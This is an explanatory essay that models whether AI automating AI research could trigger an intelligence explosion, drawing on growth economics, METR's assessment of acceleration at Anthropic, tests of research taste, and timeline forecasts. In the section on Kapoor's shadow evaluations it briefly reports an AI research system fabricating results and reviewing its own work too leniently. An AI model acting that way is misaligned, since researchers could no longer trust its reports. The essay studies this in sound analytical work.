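Doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41 percent, doubling the equipment by 23 percent and doubling the market by 15 percent. So three careful studies could each find that a different input mattered, and all be right. It would be a mistake to call any one input "the" bottleneck, because progress depends on all three, just as a field's area depends on both its length and its width.

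If inputs can't replace each other at all, only one limits progress at a time, so adding more of either of two inputs could speed progress only at different times or in different places. The three studies cover different fields and decades, so their results are compatible with a single bottleneck in each field: expert knowledge in chemistry, academic posts in mathematics and customers in drugs.

Small changes provide little evidence about which of these explanations is right. The table uses the earlier formula for the case where people can't move between tasks. It assumes that researchers take two-thirds of the budget, holds everything else fixed, and ignores duplicated work.

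| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 2 times as many researchers | Progress with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | no faster |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 1.6 times | about 460 times |

The Soviet émigrés amounted to only 1.5 percent of active American mathematicians. We could learn little about the effects of a thousandfold change from even a perfect study of one that small.

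A large increase in one input also makes it obvious which input is scarce. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 1,000 times as many researchers, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by about 0.1 percent, while doubling everything else would make it almost twice as fast.

### If researchers became a thousand times as numerous

Kremer's basic model predicts the largest speedup. In it, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, so a thousand times as many people would make a year's progress in less than nine hours. Mokyr's account implies large gains where people already understand why their techniques work. Elsewhere, researchers would first have to find out why, which takes experiments as well as thought.

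If Allen is right, inventors would develop many machines that had not been worth the cost of development, but owners would still not use a machine that cost more than the labour it saved. In the low-wage country of the earlier example, the $100 machine would lose money even if its design were free. The extra researchers could help there only by cutting the cost of making it below $50 or by making it save more labour.

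Schmookler's chapter title suggests that invention would hardly increase, because the market would be no bigger. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, however, the market determines how much companies spend on research, not how many inventions they get for the money. Suppose companies spend $1 billion a year on drugs that cost $100 million each to develop, which gives ten new drugs. If the whole cost is researchers' pay, and abundance cuts that pay to a thousandth, the same money buys 10,000 drugs, each of which soon loses its customers to a better one. If half the cost is trials whose price doesn't change, the same money buys about 20.

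Where ideas get harder to find, a thousandfold increase in researchers would cause a burst of progress and then a slowdown. With returns to research of 5, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research doubles chip density five times, a single doubling of density takes about 15 percent more cumulative research, or a little over two years at the current rate. A thousand times as many researchers would finish that work in less than a day, and each later doubling would take 15 percent longer than the one before. But nobody could build and test a new generation of chips in a day, so factories and experiments would become the limit almost immediately.

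In a model like Alston and Pardey's, the gain is a one-off. Useful knowledge would grow 1,000-fold, and then researchers would spend all their time replacing knowledge that became obsolete. If 1 percent more knowledge made the economy 0.1 percent more productive, productivity would double and then stop growing.

EIG doubts that even millions of AI researchers would automatically produce a boom, because slower growth seems to come from trends that affect all firms, whether or not they have new ideas. Evidence from Fort and colleagues is more encouraging, since firms with more patents still grow faster, about as reliably as they did 40 years ago.

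## When AI replaces researchers instead of assisting them

I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion involved a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, a definition Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The prediction depended on counting machine design as one of those activities.

Under Good's definition, the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so they have no thinking left to do. A machine that surpassed them at most intellectual activities might still need them for the rest. Even full replacement doesn't guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that good ideas may become too hard to find, or the research may run short of something other than thought. Good gave a reason to expect a feedback loop, but he didn't show that it would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

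### When people have no tasks left

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled automation as machines gradually taking over a range of necessary tasks. (The Joneses' separate models appeared earlier.) The three economists concluded from Baumol's cost disease that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

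Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this model to AI research. Suppose only people can do a share h of the research tasks, the human-only share. Even unlimited AI labour on the other tasks can then raise research effort to at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−ε))

times what the human researchers would achieve alone. Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the ceiling is the same as in the earlier formula for people who move freely between tasks.

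For example, suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and an elasticity of 0.5. Its AI systems supply as much labour as 10,000 researchers, but only on tasks the AI can do. The table shows the laboratory's total research effort, measured in human researchers, as the AI labour keeps doubling.

| AI labour | Effort if 10% of tasks are human-only | Gain from the last doubling | Effort if no tasks are human-only |
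|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,500 | – | 10,100 |
| 20,000 | 7,100 | 29% | 20,100 |
| 40,000 | 8,300 | 17% | 40,100 |
| 80,000 | 9,100 | 9% | 80,100 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | – | Unlimited |

At first, the fully automated laboratory has less than twice the research effort of the other. The difference matters more later, because each further doubling of AI labour nearly doubles the automated laboratory's effort, while the other gains less and less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this may distinguish AI from earlier feedback loops, such as chips that help design chips. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement to it speeds up a larger part of the research.

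They estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. They argue that this could matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. But cutting the number of researchers can slow progress much more than raising it by the same factor speeds progress up. Suppose researchers take two-thirds of the budget, everything else stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and other inputs is 0.5. A tenth as many researchers would then make progress seven times slower, while ten times as many would make it only 2.5 times faster.

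Having many AI researchers is also not enough if they are bad at some of the work. Tadepalli notes that in simpler models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The task model avoids this by making some tasks impossible for weaker researchers. For tasks that AI can do, however, the model still allows a larger number of researchers to make up for lower quality.

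### Returns to research in AI

Epoch AI describes the fully automated loop in its simplest form. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Ord writes the standard model as

yearly improvement in A = constant × (research labour)^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research labour is proportional to A, so the equation becomes

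yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if this exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. The returns to research, λ/β, must therefore exceed 1, the same condition as for engineers running on their own chips.

Researchers usually estimate the returns by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

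| Type of AI | Estimate by | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the efficiency of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The earlier figures for chip density implied returns of about 5, so the case for a runaway is much less clear in AI software than it would have been for engineers running on the chips they designed.

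Returns slightly above 1 could still have large effects. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else ran short, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

This calculation relies on estimates from periods when computing power for experiments was also growing. Applying them to a developer with a fixed number of chips assumes that extra AI labour can make up for the experiments that more computing power would have allowed.

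Ord also objects to calling this an intelligence explosion, because AI in the model gets cheaper to run, and so more plentiful, but not more intelligent. He calls it an "efficiency explosion" instead. He regards it as something like a lower bound on what might happen, since developers could also use AI researchers to make AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

### How strong the loop is before full automation

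Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that applies even while people still do some of the research. Suppose researchers make algorithms 1 percent more efficient. The next AI models are then more capable, which adds to research effort, which in turn produces more algorithmic progress. Four elasticities describe this loop:

- **a:** the response of yearly improvement to better algorithms, with research effort held fixed
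- **b:** the response of yearly improvement to more research effort
- **c:** the response of research effort to AI capability
- **d:** the response of AI capability to better algorithms

Making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the yearly improvement by a + b·c·d percent. If that is more than 1 percent, the improvement grows faster than the algorithms themselves, so progress accelerates. When a is below 1, the condition a + b·c·d > 1 is equivalent to

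b/(1−a) × c × d > 1

The first term, b/(1−a), represents the returns to research. In the fully automated model above, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so c × d equals 1 and only the returns matter. If only humans can do a fixed share of the research, c eventually falls towards zero as AI improves, and the loop weakens.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes the returns to research 1. They take d to be 6.5, from the past relationship between index scores and training compute. So the condition is

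1 × c × 6.5 > 1

and c has to be above about 0.15. This means that one more index point, the difference between the models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The condition for progress to accelerate is therefore that a 4.5-point rise at least doubles research effort.

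Cunningham and colleagues then estimate what an index point has actually been worth. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

which is below the threshold. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 48 percent to research effort, so the loop helps but can't sustain acceleration by itself.

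Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from users of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong number to divide by. But an average over 16 points can obscure a recent increase. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 0.17, which is above the threshold. The researchers expect the value of a point to be rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

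The result also depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The paper cites one estimate that the whole development process improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research inputs, the returns would then be 2.1 and the threshold only 0.07, so even the average of 0.09 would exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

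### Growth spurts

Meeting the condition today doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one necessary algorithm but not another. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 90 for a process AI can improve and 10 for one it can't. As the AI gets better, it improves the first process by larger and larger factors.

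| Round | Factor by which AI improves the first process | Computing power for the first process | Computing power for the second process | Total | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 18% |

For three rounds, this looks like the start of runaway progress. Then the second process uses most of the computing power, and progress nearly stops even though the AI is improving the first process faster than ever.

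A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

They cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The test covers only one task, and METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run, but the result is what one would expect if the agents quickly used up the easy improvements.

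A spurt could last a long time if AI learned to improve the second process before that process became the bottleneck. So the prediction that progress will stall depends on AI remaining unable to help with something essential.

### A human-only share that keeps shrinking

In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over more and more research tasks but never all of them. Progress in capability lets AI do tasks that only people could do before, and progress in efficiency gets more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent and efficiency rises by η percent.

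Two limits apply to research effort. It can't exceed the total labour of people and AI, which eventually grows as fast as efficiency. It also can't exceed the ceiling set by the human-only tasks, which rises as those tasks shrink. In the long run it follows whichever limit grows more slowly, so progress accelerates only if both grow fast enough to overcome harder ideas:

λη > β and λμ/(1−ε) > β

The first inequality is the full-automation condition, except that efficiency no longer has to rise in exact proportion to the technology. The second requires human-only tasks to disappear fast enough.

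Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If AI gets cheaper to run but learns few new tasks, the tasks that still need people limit the laboratory's research. If it learns new tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The laboratory in the earlier example, with 100 people and 10,000 researchers' worth of AI labour, can never have a research effort above that of 10,100 researchers, however many tasks its AI can do.

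Tadepalli estimates the returns for both conditions, each of which requires returns above 1. The efficiency returns are 1.07, the ratio of yearly growth in efficiency (about 0.92) to yearly growth in research inputs (0.86), both in natural logarithms. The capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, so three doublings would leave less than 7 percent. Because the model holds computing power fixed, Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent of horizon growth that came from better software.

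METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, so they may not represent the work of an AI company. Real research could include a larger share of very long tasks, which would take more doublings to automate. The lowest value that Tadepalli considers for this would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming that research tasks can't replace each other at all would reduce the returns to about 1.3. The condition still holds with either change alone, but both together reduce the returns to about 0.5.

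Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. That figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the runs, so in this model the cost of running AI is more likely than the tasks left to people to prevent an explosion.

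That finding depends on the human-only share shrinking indefinitely. If people always had to do 1 percent of the tasks, research effort would again have a fixed ceiling. The ceiling would be 100 times the human researchers' own effort with an elasticity of zero, but about 130,000 times with Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61. So a permanent human role would rule out endless acceleration but could still allow enormous progress first. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency.

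### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson and colleagues model several fields of research in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better AI software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together. Suppose 1 percent better software raises yearly improvement by 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, while 1 percent better chips raises it by 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Neither field could accelerate by itself, since 0.6 is below 1. But when both technologies improve by 1 percent, yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1 percent, so together they accelerate.

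In one simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other fields. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. This suggests that other fields would need only a little automation once software research needed no people. It isn't a forecast of when AI will do all the researchers' work, because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated.

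Fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks in their model for much the same reason as in Tadepalli's. With an elasticity of 0.5, reducing the human-only share from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 times what people could achieve alone. If the share keeps falling quickly, the ceiling can rise fast enough to allow acceleration. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

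### A minimum time for each generation

These models treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to design, train and test each generation of a model before it can help with the next. Ord shows that infinite growth at a finite date requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If every generation takes at least a month, a developer can complete at most 12 in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

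The earlier example of a product cycle with six months of human work had a similar limit. Ord's result is more general because the minimum time could come from people, a training run or a chip factory. Replacing the researchers would remove only the human part of that minimum.

Even if each product generation takes a minimum time, growth can still accelerate as long as the improvements get bigger, although it can never become infinite. For example, if the next three generations improved machine speed by factors of 2, 4 and 16, instead of doubling it each time, growth would keep accelerating even though each generation still took six months.

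Ord thinks it fairly plausible that growth will speed up as AI replaces people, settle at a much faster steady rate when generations can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some upper limit. He warns against reading too much into the early part of such a curve. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be very fast, but that pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes, especially the training stages.

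## How far AI has relieved the human limit in AI research

How close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders relied mostly on companies' own figures until the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR's evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

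METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and that the pace otherwise did not change.

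When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has a fairly detailed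 case that progress sped up, but only METR's judgement that AI was the main cause, which is the claim that matters for a feedback loop.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic published a report in August that put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, and a private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

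The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, argues that the company had already crossed it.

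### From one person's output to better models

Individual productivity, research effort and capability progress are easy to confuse. Individual productivity is how much one researcher gets done in a day. Research effort is all the work that goes into finding better methods, so it also depends on how many researchers there are and how much AI does without them. Capability progress is how quickly the finished models improve, which depends on research effort, experiments, training compute and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. A large gain in individual productivity can therefore produce a much smaller gain in capability progress.

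Cotra uses progress in AI capability to infer the labour behind it. Suppose better software and more training compute each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. If total progress doubles from 1 unit a year to 2, compute still supplies 0.5, so software has to supply 1.5, three times as much as before.

Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on experimental compute, the computing power they use to try out ideas. If both matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster than before, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling software progress would take nine times as much labour.

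Cotra allows for a somewhat smaller software speed-up and gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. A speed-up of 10 here means that researchers do ten days' work in a day, not that a company has ten times the staff. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The match between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because almost any number the staff gave would have fitted. With the same half-and-half assumptions, a capability speed-up of 1.3 would take only 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 would take 25 times. Neither would have surprised METR.

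The square root is also an assumption. It implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5 and each took half the budget, unlimited labour could at most double software progress, and tripling it would require more or better experiments. If METR's estimate is right, either labour can replace experiments fairly easily or AI is also helping Anthropic choose better experiments.

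The same rule can turn the companies' own figures into rough estimates of capability progress:

| Figure | What it measures | Implied speed-up in capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 100-fold rise in six months in the share of research compute running coding models | Resources the coding models use | Unknown |
| Anthropic: 8 times as much merged code per engineer as in 2024 | One kind of output | About 1.3 |
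| Anthropic: 4-fold gain in a staff survey | Individual productivity, by self-report | 1.5 |
| Anthropic: 12-fold gain in informal reports | Individual productivity, by self-report | 2.2 |
| METR: index scores rising 1.9 times as fast | Capability progress, whatever its cause | 1.9 |

OpenAI's figure is the largest and the least informative, because it measures the computing power the coding models use, not the useful work they do. The figure for merged code comes from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. The table uses METR's calculation that an eightfold rise in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive.

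Self-reports can also be inaccurate, because people may misjudge what they would have done without AI, or count work they would not otherwise have done, like the literature reviews in Cunningham's example. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic cited in February and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

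The self-reports are from different dates, so some of the rise from 4 to 12 may be real. If all of it is real, and the models in use improved by fewer than about seven index points between those dates, the rise would exceed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is about 15 percent per index point.

### Choosing experiments

Even at Anthropic, people still do essential work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make major advances entirely on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". The main obstacle is clearly no longer writing code or running experiments, and may now be research taste.

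*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill by giving AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so the tested model could not make up for poor ideas with good programming.

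Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts were first paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then worked under the same limits with the same coding model. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

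The main measure compares how much computing a human expert and an AI model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

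The models' final scores relative to the experts', however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. A large saving in computing can go with a small gain in results. Suppose every doubling of computing adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that ends at 1.1 would have reached 1.0 after 20 hours, a multiplier of 2, and one that ends at 1.2 would have reached it after 10 hours, a multiplier of 4. The second model's multiplier is twice as large, but its final score is only 9 percent higher.

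The multiplier is arguably the right measure for a feedback loop, because a laboratory that gets twice as much from each experiment has in effect doubled its experimental compute. But the test didn't include choosing the problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn had already done. They picked ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, whereas an experiment that takes weeks on thousands of chips gives a researcher far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. The experts also weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments, so the test doesn't show whether an expert with AI would beat AI alone.

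### Questions with no quick score

METR's next update, published on November 20, covers both easily checked work and work that depends more on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Time horizons had doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

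AI models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may be hard to define or take years to appear.

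A test of judgement about AI safety research gave a similar result. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of research proposals and tested whether models could pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that human researchers agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. TASTE scores answers against expert opinion, rather than against experimental results as TasteVal does. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them, so the 60 percent isn't proof of bad judgement.

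Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton ran the most direct test of whether AI can carry out whole research projects. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news article, describes the team's "shadow evaluations". The team gave an AI system only the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system, built around Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper.

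The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the AI's work, since they knew the question better than an ordinary reviewer and had more reason to read carefully. They rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The system did the engineering surprisingly well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, wrote a plausible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early. When the method failed, it kept narrowing its claims until they meant very little, rather than reconsidering the hypothesis, and its reviews of its own work were too lenient to stop this. It also left much of its time and computing unused, so more of either would probably not have saved these two projects.

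Two papers are a tiny sample, and the authors may have judged approaches unlike their own harshly. Some researchers thought a system with tighter controls would have avoided some of the problems, and Kapoor's team is still improving its version. Opus 4.8 is also older than Opus 5.5, the model that did best on TasteVal. One of three papers by an earlier system, the AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, scored high enough for acceptance at a conference, but Kapoor considers peer review an unreliable guide to quality.

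Models are already very good at carrying out research and at choosing experiments when results come back quickly. There is much weaker evidence that they can choose worthwhile questions or recognise when a project has failed.

### Two readings of the same speed-up

The AI Futures Project took METR's assessment as a reason to move its forecasts earlier. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had hardly changed the forecast dates. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

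All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Their methods give somewhat different dates:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
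| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal reports. If those are wrong, several of the dates will be wrong together. The three later dates could also be too late, because they come from extending trends without modelling how automation would speed them up.

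A sceptic could accept that progress has sped up without accepting the forecast, because benchmark progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated, and the change seemed to begin in 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These were a new kind of model, not the result of AI taking over research. Epoch also warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Kapoor thinks that full automation of open-ended research is still far off. If he is right, coding and routine experiments could come to cost almost nothing while people still chose the questions, and the speed-up would level off.

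Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, in its assessment, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early levelling-off. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read.

The two readings imply different speed-ups in 2027. One version of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI progress was 1.2 times as fast as the historical rate in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The excess over the historical rate therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5, in six months. If it grew by the same factor in the next six months, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as the historical rate by May 2027. If the easy gains were running out, progress would still be near 2 times as fast. A repeat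 of METR's study could probably distinguish these outcomes, but only by a small margin, because the current interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores.

Repeating the shadow evaluations with the same models would help explain the result. If progress became 3.5 times as fast while authors still rejected the AI's papers, people's choice of questions wasn't holding AI development back much. If progress stayed about twice as fast and authors still rejected the papers, human judgement would be a good explanation for the limit. But if authors accepted the papers and progress didn't speed up further, the limit would probably be experiments, computing power or something else that more researchers can't supply.

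## Limits that remain for automated researchers: experiments, computing power and data

Even if AI systems could do all the thinking in research, including choosing questions and recognising when a project has failed, they would still need computing power to test ideas, data to learn from and, in many fields, laboratories and factories. How much a shortage of any of these would slow them depends on how well extra thinking can replace it and how quickly the supply can grow.

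### Replacing computing power with thought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines how four AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 0 keeps the same amount of computing per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 1 doubles it. The baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies about six times as much computing per researcher. At that elasticity, abundant AI researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips.

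Their other model counts experiments on the scale of the company's largest models. Computing got cheaper, but those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive. The model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments.

The two models differ in whether experiments have to grow with the largest AI models. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power for experiments, each of which takes 10 units. Researchers then make the algorithms ten times as efficient. If they can learn enough from AI models of the same ability as before, an experiment now takes 1 unit, so they can run 1,000 instead of 100. But if each experiment has to use 1 percent as much computing power as the largest training run, which still uses 1,000 units, an experiment still takes 10 units and they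 can run only 100.

Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, they can run 1,000 times as many. But this is a one-off gain, so to keep escaping the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from ever smaller tests.

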